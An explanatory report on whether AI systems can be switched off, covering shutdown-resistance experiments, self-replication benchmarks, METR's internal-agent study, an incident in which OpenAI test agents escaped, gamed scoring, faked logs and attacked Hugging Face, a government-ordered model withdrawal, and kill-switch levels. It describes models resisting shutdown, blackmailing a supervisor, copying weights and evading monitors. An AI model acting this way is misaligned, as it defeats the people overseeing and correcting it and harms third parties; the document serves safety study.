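In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, California, began publishing tests of whether current models resist shutdown. The researchers gave an agent a series of maths questions and had it run a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, the agent received a message that running the command again would shut it down. It could run the command and be shut down, or it could interfere with the shutdown and keep working. Palisade counted the agent as resisting only if it managed to answer later questions.

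Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade ran more than 100,000 trials on 13 models and published the full results in 2026. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* summarises the main results. When not told to accept shutdown, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted it in 88% to 95% of trials. When the user's message told them to comply, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Stronger wording eventually reduced Grok 4's rate to 2%.

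Other reports of the same research look more alarming. According to Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted*, Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97% under stricter instructions. The reports probably differ because of where the researchers put the shutdown instruction. Palisade found that models obeyed it less often when it was in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This is odd, because developers generally train models to prioritize the system prompt.

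### Resistance or confusion

In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies how models work internally, suggested a simpler explanation than a drive to survive. The team noted that the user had asked the model both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would prevent it from doing so.

The team built a similar test and ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through 1,000 trials of each version. The team used a stricter standard than Palisade, counting anything except immediate compliance as a failure, even a harmless attempt to save answers. The two columns below therefore measure different things, but the figures in both fall sharply as the instructions become clearer.

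| Instructions to the model | Palisade: Grok 4 resisted | Google DeepMind: Gemini 2.5 Pro didn't comply at once |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about accepting shutdown | 88–95% (range for the top three models) | 93% |
| Accept a shutdown | 72% | 16% |
| Accept it even if it interferes with the task | 67% | Not tested |
| Shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 2% | 0% |
| The same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | Not tested | 0% |
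| Shut down after finishing the task | Not tested | 0% |

DeepMind's clearest instructions also specified which action counted as complying. Gemini had sometimes stopped acting, apparently treating this as the right way to accept a shutdown. The same instructions eliminated resistance in OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini over 500 trials.

The replacement warning is the most informative result. If these models had a strong drive to survive, it should have appeared when they were warned that they were about to be wiped, and it didn't. *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, a 2025 Palisade post, found that clearer instructions reduced resistance without eliminating it. When DeepMind's team tried Palisade's clearer wordings in its version of the test, they worked less well than the team's own.

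The two groups therefore disagree mainly about what the results mean. An online critic of the DeepMind reply argued that the models had recognised that staying on would help them finish, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts, and that current models just give more weight to explicit instructions. On this view, developers can't write an instruction against every harmful shortcut, and training on longer tasks will strengthen the reasoning that leads to such shortcuts. A defender of the reply distinguished between avoiding shutdown to finish a particular task and a general tendency towards self-preservation. The maths test is good evidence of the first but little or no evidence of the second.

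The critic seems right that the first is already a safety problem, because people who need to stop a system in an emergency may not have written its instructions carefully. DeepMind's team partly agrees, and describes the danger as accidents from ambiguous instructions rather than models pursuing their own agenda. But the effect of wording suggests that *c* is quite easy to raise in these models, at least in a simple test.

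*Revisiting the shutdown problem* adds that the task involved no serious harm and that most of the stubborn resistance came from one of the 13 models. Other scenarios give mixed results. In a 2025 Anthropic experiment, Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) describes later DeepMind tests in which sabotage for self-preservation almost disappeared when the prompts didn't stress the importance of the goal. The DeepMind researchers say businesses almost never use prompts that stress it.

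Fortune also reports a study from Berkeley and Santa Cruz in which Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism of another AI model that it had worked well with. Dawn Song, one of the researchers, said the prompts did not stress a goal. If that result holds up, ambiguous instructions can't explain every case of interference.

### Giving an AI the goal of shutting down

Conitzer proposes reversing the incentive to avoid shutdown by giving an AI system the primary goal of shutting itself down and a secondary goal of doing useful work. A dangerously capable system would reach its off switch and turn itself off, while one too weak to reach the switch would do the useful work instead. The proposal uses the less familiar half of Thornley's theorem, which concerns agents that prefer to be off.

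The design has two sandboxes (sealed computing environments), one inside the other, with the off switch between them. The outer sandbox is as strong as engineers can make it. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any worrying ability also provides a way out. For example, designers could set up a website that shuts the system down when visited, and tell the system about it. A system that gained unrestricted web access could then use it to switch itself off. Designers could also include puzzles about what other people believe, which a system able to manipulate people should be able to solve.

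This system would have a reason to set off the alarm, whereas most alarms fail if a system learns to avoid them. Conitzer sketches a proof that developers using this method would never create a dangerous system if four assumptions hold.

1. For every dangerous set of abilities, there is a weaker set that is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
2. Developers test a system at this weaker level before they try a dangerous one.
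3. That system immediately escapes the inner sandbox and presses the switch.
4. Developers then stop building stronger systems.

Before creating a dangerous system, developers would have tested a weaker one that shut itself down. By the fourth assumption, they would have stopped development at that point.

Conitzer admits these assumptions are strong. The first requires designers to anticipate every dangerous ability, and the second rules out a sudden jump in capability. The third is doubtful because a system may not pursue the goal people meant to give it. It might shut itself down in a destructive way, or first create other AI systems to make sure it stays off. If its training taught it to complete every objective, it might also postpone the shutdown until it finished its secondary task. In Palisade's experiments, models facing a similar conflict often put the task first.

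The fourth assumption is that developers will halt development when the valve gives a warning. After an unexpected shutdown, a company might instead strengthen the inner sandbox and restart the system, then do the same again the next time.

The method also has practical problems. The system might waste time looking for the switch, although Conitzer thinks designers could make it give up after a short while. Worse, the system might work well for years and then find a way to shut itself down after people have come to depend on it. Conitzer recommends the method only as an addition to other safeguards and warns against false confidence in it.

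### Copies on other machines

Even a model that always accepts shutdown may be hard to stop if copies of it are running elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench* (2025) divided autonomous replication into four abilities: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining money or compute, setting up a copy on new machines, and keeping it there without people regaining control. Its 20 groups of tasks, all run in a sealed environment, ranged from opening a cloud computing account to maintaining a network of copies.

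The best of the seven models was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. This is a generous measure, since a model that succeeds in only 7% of single attempts would meet it. On the hardest versions of the tasks, the number fell to 9 groups. The models were good at dealing with cloud providers, but they all failed a simulated identity check and struggled to keep copies running.

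The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that on 11 of RepliBench's 20 task groups, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models exceeded 60% by summer 2025. The institute had not seen any model try to replicate itself spontaneously. RepliBench tested each ability separately, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model could perform all the steps in sequence.

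Palisade has since tested the whole sequence. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues told agents to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer and set up a working model there. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of the runs in which it didn't refuse. Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. The success rate for OpenAI's models rose from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.4 refused more than half the time.

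These agents copied the weights of Qwen, a Chinese model that anyone can download, because Claude and GPT models can't access their own weights. The 81% therefore measures the ability to install a model on a new machine, not whether Claude could escape from Anthropic's servers. Some Qwen models did copy themselves. In one run, a Qwen model that fits on a single data-centre chip spread from one machine to three more across three continents in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt.

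The target computers were easy to break into because each had one simple weakness and no active defences, and the agents already knew which machine to attack. Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert quoted in Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, compared such test environments to "soft jelly". Air and colleagues think the main obstacle in the real world would be finding vulnerable machines with suitable chips.

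A low success rate is less reassuring for programs that copy themselves than for most other attacks. Such a program spreads if each copy makes, on average, more than one new copy before somebody removes it. At a success rate of 6%, this takes about 17 attempts. If each attempt took an hour, a copy with enough targets could make 17 attempts in less than a day. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) found that in an isolated network, individual attacks often failed, but the remaining copies kept trying until one worked.

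The newest tests involve much cheaper hardware. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports Anthropic's tests of whether models could spread across household devices. The researchers split a small Google model across 15 television boxes that cost about $55 each, and it ran, though slowly (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). In a separate test, they released an AI worm into a simulated network of eight machines. GLM-5.2, a larger Chinese model that anyone can download, reached all eight in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but couldn't combine them.

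Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the same rate. They expect any such worm to spread slowly, with infections doubling over days. But if the number of infected devices doubled every three days, one device would become about a thousand in a month, and no company could turn them off centrally. Gregory Kurtzer, a software executive quoted by Nolan, objected that the researchers' software had launched the models, that the prompts told them to spread, and that the target machines required no password. His objection is a good reason to doubt that such a worm would succeed in real homes today, but a weaker reason to doubt the trend, because an attacker could also launch a model and tell it to spread.

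### From a test to a real shutdown

The Palisade and Anthropic results show that some models can copy a working AI system onto poorly defended machines, since one success is enough to show that an ability exists under the conditions of a test. Uuk and colleagues had rated the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two older studies they reviewed on it had conflicting results.

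Trials that find no resistance to shutdown prove much less than trials that find some. If a model complies in all 1,000 trials, its true rate of resistance could still be as high as 0.3% at the usual 95% confidence level, or up to 3,000 cases in a million shutdowns. Small samples that do find resistance are also imprecise. If a model resists in four of five trials, its true rate could be anywhere from about 28% to over 99%.

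The larger problem is that researchers choose the conditions, and a change of wording can make a model that nearly always resisted shutdown nearly always comply. Models may also behave differently because they recognise a test. In the DeepMind experiment that warned Gemini to accept a shutdown, Gemini wrote in its reasoning that the shutdown message might be part of the real challenge in 89% of the trials where it didn't comply. In RepliBench, some models noticed that the environment was simulated and refused to continue. Recognising a test can therefore make a model look either more or less dangerous than it would be in use.

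Whether a model would try to replicate is a separate question from whether it can. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which Claude 3 Opus tried to copy its weights out in 35% to 80% of trials, after researchers trained it on documents indicating that Anthropic would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. Without that training, the rate was 0.5%. Nobody knows how often similar circumstances arise in ordinary use. Some evidence has to come from real incidents, such as the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

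None of these percentages estimates *k*, the chance that an attempt to stop a dangerous system succeeds. In Palisade's maths test, the agent could reach the program that was about to shut it down. An operator who cuts the power to a data centre uses a switch the model can't reach, so a 95% rate of interference in the test doesn't imply a 95% chance that the operator would fail. A real shutdown could also fail even if the model complied, for example because the operator hesitated.

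## What happened when AI systems escaped or were switched off

Laboratory tests can't show whether people will notice a misbehaving AI system and stop it in time, or what they will have to give up to do so. Only a few real cases bear on these questions. In July 2026, AI agents broke out of a test at OpenAI and attacked another company, and OpenAI found out a week after the attack had ended. In two other cases, in 2023 and 2026, a government order led a company to switch off a working product.

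### What agents could do inside AI companies

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined whether the agents that AI companies use internally could start a rogue deployment and keep it going. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their chains of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. The companies also shared unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. METR sorted the evidence into means, motive and opportunity.

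METR used six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own systems, to judge what AI agents could do. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), agents could complete software projects that would take a human expert days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were significantly weaker at strategy, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do.

Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work, or to look as if they had. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

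A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. An AI model would have found this harder, because it plans in a chain of thought that the monitors can read. METR judged that the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's notes.

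METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. The agents' main weakness was a lack of stealth and strategic judgement, which a better model might not share. Because the models were improving quickly, METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

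"Plausibly" is METR's judgement, not a measured probability. The companies could have withdrawn from the exercise unannounced, and they could remove unpublished information about themselves. METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, partly to protect its working relationships. Even so, few outsiders have had this much access. The reassuring part of the conclusion holds only if someone starts the investigation and treats the shutdown as urgent.

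### The Hugging Face incident

Less than four months later, agents at OpenAI, one of the four companies, escaped during ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but the agents were still supposed to work alone and without internet access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with the research group Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

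Nobody had told the agents to attack anyone. Some of the test's 898 tasks were probably impossible, and OpenAI reported that 198 had never been solved by any of its models. The agents soon found a way to produce the right answers without doing the work, but expected the scoring program to detect this. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so that they could avoid detection. OpenAI's version of the test did not check how agents had got their answers, so they gained nothing from the attack.

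According to METR, the agents were therefore trying to get a better test score, not to survive. This fits the theory of instrumental convergence, since even a trivial goal gave them a reason to collect passwords and take over computers. The case also fits the laboratory finding that instructions strongly affect how models behave. When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software from its commercial products, it found that models could be more than 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure.

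| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| May | Left messages for one another and reached the internet | A team at OpenAI noticed some of this |
| 26–27 June | Took control of a shared internal service | Staff investigated an alert and advised that the test need not stop |
| 4–7 July | Overloaded the service until it failed | OpenAI took it offline, rebuilt it and restarted the tests |
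| 8 July | Regained internet access and set up a new message board | Nobody intervened |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and locked them out |
| 19 July | Took control of a group of OpenAI's research computers | An alert led OpenAI to investigate |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI began a shutdown, connected its agents to the attack and told the public |
| 23–29 July | | OpenAI shut down the remaining versions of the research model |

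#### The missed warnings

People noticed the problem several times before the attack. The clearest chance to stop it came on 27 June, when a security tool flagged unusual activity. The staff on call traced it to the ExploitGym test and found that agents were using an internal service as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. They still advised that there was no need to stop the test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

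OpenAI did stop a week later, after the agents' activity crashed the service on 4 July. The company took the service offline, cancelled the agents' passwords and rebuilt the service, which also erased the message board. But the managers in charge of the response didn't understand how significant the messages were, and the cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, with agents on the internet again by the next day.

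OpenAI ended this pause too early. It had fixed the flaw it knew about, but the agents found others. The rebuild also couldn't remove what the research model had learned, because OpenAI had trained that model during the weeks when earlier agents were using the first message board. It would have been useful to require an explanation of the agents' behavior before restarting, but OpenAI didn't have one until much later.

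#### How the attack ended

The attack on Hugging Face ran from early on 11 July until 13 July, over a weekend. The agents gained administrator-level control of several groups of Hugging Face's servers less than 13 hours after running their first commands on one of its machines. Of the agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

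At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running, including all eleven that METR identified as the attack's most important coordinators. METR doesn't know why, but thinks an outside process probably ended them. Activity fell sharply, and on 13 July Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents. Some noticed that their passwords had stopped working, and one wrote that it would wait for the service to recover. The agents don't seem to have fought to keep running, but they had no warning that anyone was about to stop them, so the incident is weak evidence about resistance to shutdown.

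Hugging Face detected the intrusion in about two days, faster than the median of ten for companies. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that software based on language models had picked the attack out of routine security data. The company then tried to use AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, but the safety filters on the first commercial models it tried blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. It used GLM-5.2 instead, the downloadable Chinese model that Anthropic's researchers had used in their worm experiment. Nobody can recall such a model once it has spread, which is a danger if somebody misuses it, but here it meant no outside company could withhold the model from the defenders.

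Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. It had contained the intrusion without knowing who was responsible (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI didn't know either, and on 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data. OpenAI learned about a week after the event that its agents were responsible (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*), so its own shutdown came too late to protect Hugging Face.

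#### OpenAI's shutdown

Ending the first agents' runs did not remove the stolen security keys and code they had left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI research model found these and used them to regain administrator access. This led to the takeover of OpenAI's research computers, and an alert that day finally prompted a full response.

OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs soon afterwards. On 20 July staff disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down everything using that family of research models and locked away the weights. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and inference for the model behind the attack and for models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down a version from the same family that it had overlooked.

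OpenAI took nine days to find and stop every known version of a model family, although all of them were on systems it controlled. The agents had spread through Hugging Face in only 13 hours. The shutdown worked once OpenAI made it a priority, which agrees with METR's finding from the spring. But the response to the alert of 27 June failed, since the alert came in time to prevent the attack but didn't lead anyone to stop the test.

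The shutdown seems to have disrupted OpenAI little. The company reported no effect on its customers or products, although the shutdown delayed some training of its frontier models, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Only a small number of OpenAI's own staff used the research model, so hardly anyone depended on it. The company called the incident a "warning shot". It halted one family of models and tightened its security, but continued to prepare its next model, Astra, for release. Conitzer's shutdown proposal assumes that a warning would halt development, a much stronger response than OpenAI's.

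Under OpenAI's new rules, staff are expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. The company is also working on a system that would end a test automatically if nobody answers the alert. A test should now stop unless somebody can show that it is safe. This is probably the most useful change, because on 27 June the test continued by default. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the attack. That may be right, but the company already knew what to look for when it made the estimate.

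#### Gaps in the investigation

Most of what the public knows about the incident comes from OpenAI or material it supplied. Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent a total of six days at the company. They looked almost entirely at 7 to 13 July, so they did not examine the agents' behaviour in May, the later takeover of OpenAI's computers or the quality of OpenAI's response. OpenAI could remove unpublished information from their report, though METR stated that OpenAI made no undisclosed removals that were important to the conclusions. Forlini notes that OpenAI has not published the exact instructions it gave the agents.

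METR also had more data than its investigators could read in six days. It had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, and estimated that they covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. The investigators therefore relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR caught them making errors and could not rule out that they had been deliberately misleading.

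METR also found faked records of agents' actions in at least 96 of the transcripts. All the fakes it noticed were small experiments, apparently meant to fool the scoring program and not people. OpenAI reported that none of the tampering it had seen affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately rely on. The two reports don't make clear whether METR and OpenAI disagree or are describing different records. This matters for any future shutdown because people decide whether to stop a system largely from its logs.

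### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A month before the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic had switched off two of its models in an evening. They were Fable 5, which it had released to the public that week, and Mythos 5, a more powerful model that only selected organisations could use. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time on 12 June 2026, the company received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Kahn (2026) had reported the withdrawal by 12:25 a.m., about seven hours after the letter arrived.

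This was much faster than OpenAI's shutdown, but also much easier. Anthropic knew where the models were running, controlled every account and was willing to comply, even though it disagreed with the order. Nothing suggests that the models resisted. The case shows how quickly a company can act and what the law allows, but not whether people could stop a system that did resist. Anthropic also kept the weights, and closing users' access is only one level at which people can switch AI off.

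#### The legal basis

The Commerce Department used export controls, which limit the goods and technologies that companies may send abroad. The department can write to a single company and require a licence immediately, without consulting the public. It had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. American law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order could apply to Anthropic's foreign staff there.

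The law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a 2018 statute that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation covering products that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

Both were new uses of the law. The Commerce Department had never treated an AI model itself, rather than its weights or source code, as a controlled technology. It had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export if they received no technology or code. Anthropic's customers never receive the weights, so the order seems to contradict that advice. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which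 suggests that some legislators thought the department lacked that power. Rozenshtein nevertheless considers the legal theory plausible on its face, at least for the weights and perhaps for some dangerous outputs.

#### The disputed reasons

The government didn't publish the order or its reasons. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both sides had found a way around Fable's safeguards. He said this made the model usable as a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. The partner was reportedly Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors.

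Anthropic said the method was narrow and had revealed only a few minor software flaws. It said the government already knew about these flaws and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them. In a statement quoted in KIRO 7's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), the company called the order a "misunderstanding" and complained that the letter did not specify the security concern.

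The outcome of the dispute doesn't settle who was right. According to Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models*, the government lifted the controls after Anthropic added safeguards, which suggests there was something to fix. But Anthropic said, according to Free Press Journal, that government researchers had tested both the old and new safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, it is hard to see why the original model had to be withdrawn so urgently. However, Anthropic had an interest in presenting the tests favourably.

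#### The effect on users

On 26 June the government let approved American organisations, including some that run critical infrastructure, use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. *Fable's Return and Fallout* records that access returned first on Anthropic's own platforms and later for customers who used the model through Amazon, Google or Microsoft.

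At least one customer sued over the loss. Legion LegalTech, which used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, asked a court to cancel the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's powers. For most customers the harm was probably modest. Fable 5 had been public for less than a week, so they had little time to build anything around it, and the order didn't affect Anthropic's older models or its competitors' models. A shutdown would do far more harm if it removed a model that hospitals or banks had relied on for years, or every comparable model at once.

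*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a fragile truce between Anthropic and the administration. The halt ended in under three weeks, which is mildly encouraging for anyone worried that temporary halts become permanent. But both sides wanted it to end, because Anthropic was losing business and the government had reason to fear that a long ban would damage confidence in the American AI industry.

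#### Criticism of the order

Critics objected more to how the government used this kill switch than to its having one. Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a fair and transparent legal process, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued for such a power days earlier. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) argues that one-off private orders leave the industry and the public uninformed about the threat. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set clear standards and a defined procedure.

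The order also looked selective. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities, and it was already in a legal dispute with Anthropic over a Pentagon blacklisting. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. Whatever the officials' motives, developers will be less willing to build reliable kill switches or report dangerous flaws if they expect officials to use either against companies they dislike.

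Rozenshtein also points out that the order's ban on foreign employees could have kept some of the researchers best able to fix the problem away from the model. An emergency order that stopped public use but allowed supervised repair work would have avoided this.

In the government's defence, it had few other tools. An executive order signed ten days earlier had set up a process for vetting new models, but participation was voluntary. Giving the company a full hearing first would have taken much longer than an evening, which could be too long in a real emergency. A law could allow an immediate shutdown but require officials to publish their reasons and defend them before a judge within days.

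### Italy's ChatGPT ban

The best measurements of what people lose when a government blocks an AI service come from an earlier and smaller case, Italy in 2023. At the end of March that year, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal information to train its models, hadn't properly informed the people concerned and didn't check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy. In April the authority published its conditions for lifting the order, and OpenAI restored the service on 28 April after adding privacy notices, an age check and a way for people to object to the use of their data.

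This conditional pause worked as its designers intended, although its conditions were easy to meet. They concerned privacy, and a company could satisfy them in weeks with new forms and notices. A company could not satisfy a requirement to prove safety in the same way.

The block was sudden and affected only Italy, so economists could compare Italians with similar people elsewhere. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky did this in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), using the hourly coding output of more than 8,000 professional programmers on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. In the first two working days after the block, the Italian programmers' output fell by about half compared with that of programmers in other European countries, then recovered.

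If the recovery was complete, each programmer lost the equivalent of about one day's work in a four-week ban. The recovery was probably quick partly because people got round the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a significant rise in Italians' use of tools for evading censorship, including Tor, a network that hides where a user is. ChatGPT was still running in other countries, so Italians could use it by appearing to be abroad. This would not have restored access to Fable 5, which Anthropic had switched off worldwide.

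In a later paper, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), Kreitmeir and Raschky studied more than 36,000 GitHub users. After the ban, experienced programmers in Italy became less productive at routine tasks, but less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code. Losing ChatGPT may have helped some beginners, perhaps because they had been spending time on poor suggestions. The first study's 50% drop is therefore not a reliable estimate of how losing an AI tool affects programmers in general.

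Both studies also describe people who had used ChatGPT for four months at most and could still use other AI tools, such as GitHub's coding assistant. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI companies. A similar ban would now interrupt much more work, and programmers who had stopped writing code by hand might not recover within two days.

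## Studies of how running AI could be switched off

When Italy blocked ChatGPT and when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, the company running the AI was known and was willing to stop it. Researchers have studied harder cases, in which an AI runs on machines that its developer doesn't control or can't find. The measures they consider range from closing one account to detonating nuclear weapons in space, and the most destructive are also among the least certain to work.

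### Where people can intervene

Refineries and chemical plants have emergency systems that stop a process when instruments detect dangerous conditions. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, who calls the AI version "a little bit more of an aspiration than a reality". One difficulty is that different organisations control the software, networks, chips and electricity that an AI system needs.

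*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026), an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides the possible measures into levels. At each level, someone is technically able to shut the AI down, but that may not be the company that developed it. The examples below include those in the analysis and other measures that companies have used or engineers have proposed.

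| Level | Who holds the switch | Narrow action | Broad action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | The company that sells access, or the customer's own administrators | End one session | Close a whole organisation's account |
| Model | The developer, if nobody else has the weights | Restrict what some users can do | Withdraw the model from everyone |
| Network | Internet providers and the owners of local networks | Block one address | Cut the links between many addresses |
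| Chip | The data centre's operator, or a licensing authority if the chips were designed for one | Disconnect one chip | Disable every chip of a certain type |
| Data centre | Its operator or electricity supplier | Cut the power to some servers | Cut the power to the whole site |

A broad action does more damage because it stops everything that shares the same equipment. If a data centre is running 10,000 jobs and one of them is dangerous, cutting the power also stops the other 9,999. Blocking a network address may cut off a whole office.

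The most precise switches are at the account level. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from Salesforce-owned MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a customer's entire account. It blocks the credentials the agent needs to do its job. MuleSoft says this works even if the agent tries to evade it. That may be true of the credentials MuleSoft manages, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face collected passwords from elsewhere.

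Anthropic used the model-level switch in June 2026, when it withdrew two models from every user. At the chip level, Nitzberg suggests building chips that stop working unless they receive a message from an authority every minute. People could then stop a chip without knowing where it was, although a fault that blocked the messages would stop legitimate work too.

### A known account and an unknown machine

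Suppose a criminal opens an account with an AI company and uses an agent to steal passwords from small businesses. According to Feldgoise and colleagues, officials who want to order a shutdown need to know where the incident is coming from, which action would stop it with the least disruption, who is able to take that action, and how to check that it worked.

When a criminal uses a company's AI model through an account, the company's logs show which account is sending the commands. Staff can close that account and cancel its keys within minutes, which cuts off service to only one customer, and then check the logs to see whether the activity has ended. If the criminal opens new accounts, the company can block the network address or the harness, the software that turns a model into an agent.

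Suppose the agent runs on a model that anyone can download, and has copied it onto computers it broke into. No company can stop it by closing an account. Victims can see which addresses the attacks come from, but those machines may belong to other victims. Investigators have to find the owners, perhaps in several countries, and persuade each one to unplug a computer that seems to be working normally. Internet providers could block the addresses sooner, but that would also cut off the owners. Nobody has a log that covers every copy, so if the attacks stop for a week, investigators can't tell whether the agent is gone or waiting.

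Feldgoise and colleagues expect that shutting down an escaped agent would require a combination of broader measures and much more coordination. They accept that a more disruptive shutdown may be justified in that case, depending on how far the incident has spread.

In both cases somebody has to notice the problem first. Anthropic tested its automated monitoring on 40 simulated attacks, running each one ten times. Axios reports that half the attacks escaped detection in all ten trials, and that the monitors caught only eight every time. Anthropic designed these attacks for the test, so the figures don't measure how the monitors perform on ordinary misbehaviour. But an agent that wanted to avoid a shutdown would also choose methods that are hard to detect.

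Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told Hall that a local cut-off is probably trivial to build because "you literally unplug a cable", but a worldwide one is almost impossible. He thinks local measures could have been enough for the incidents seen so far. His larger worry is that companies have little incentive to use local switches, since a shutdown interrupts their work and may help their competitors. Eran Kahana, a researcher at Stanford Law School, says that companies that haven't agreed in advance on a policy for using a kill switch "have no prayer".

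### Why switching off is not removing

Because the stored weights survive a shutdown, reversal would require finding and deleting every copy of them.

The largest models are small enough to copy easily. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, contains 2.8 trillion learned numbers. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes it as the largest model with downloadable weights at the time. Its files take up about 1.56 terabytes, so they fit on a two-terabyte portable drive and would take about three and a half hours to download over a one-gigabit internet connection.

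Running K3 is harder than storing it. 爱范儿's *Kimi K3开源最大的好处，不是给你下载来用* (2026), from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 specialised chips. By the outlet's rough calculation, a hobbyist would need at least 25 Mac minis just to hold the weights in memory, and the machines might still be too slow to use. Most people therefore can't run K3 at home, but plenty of companies, universities and governments have enough hardware.

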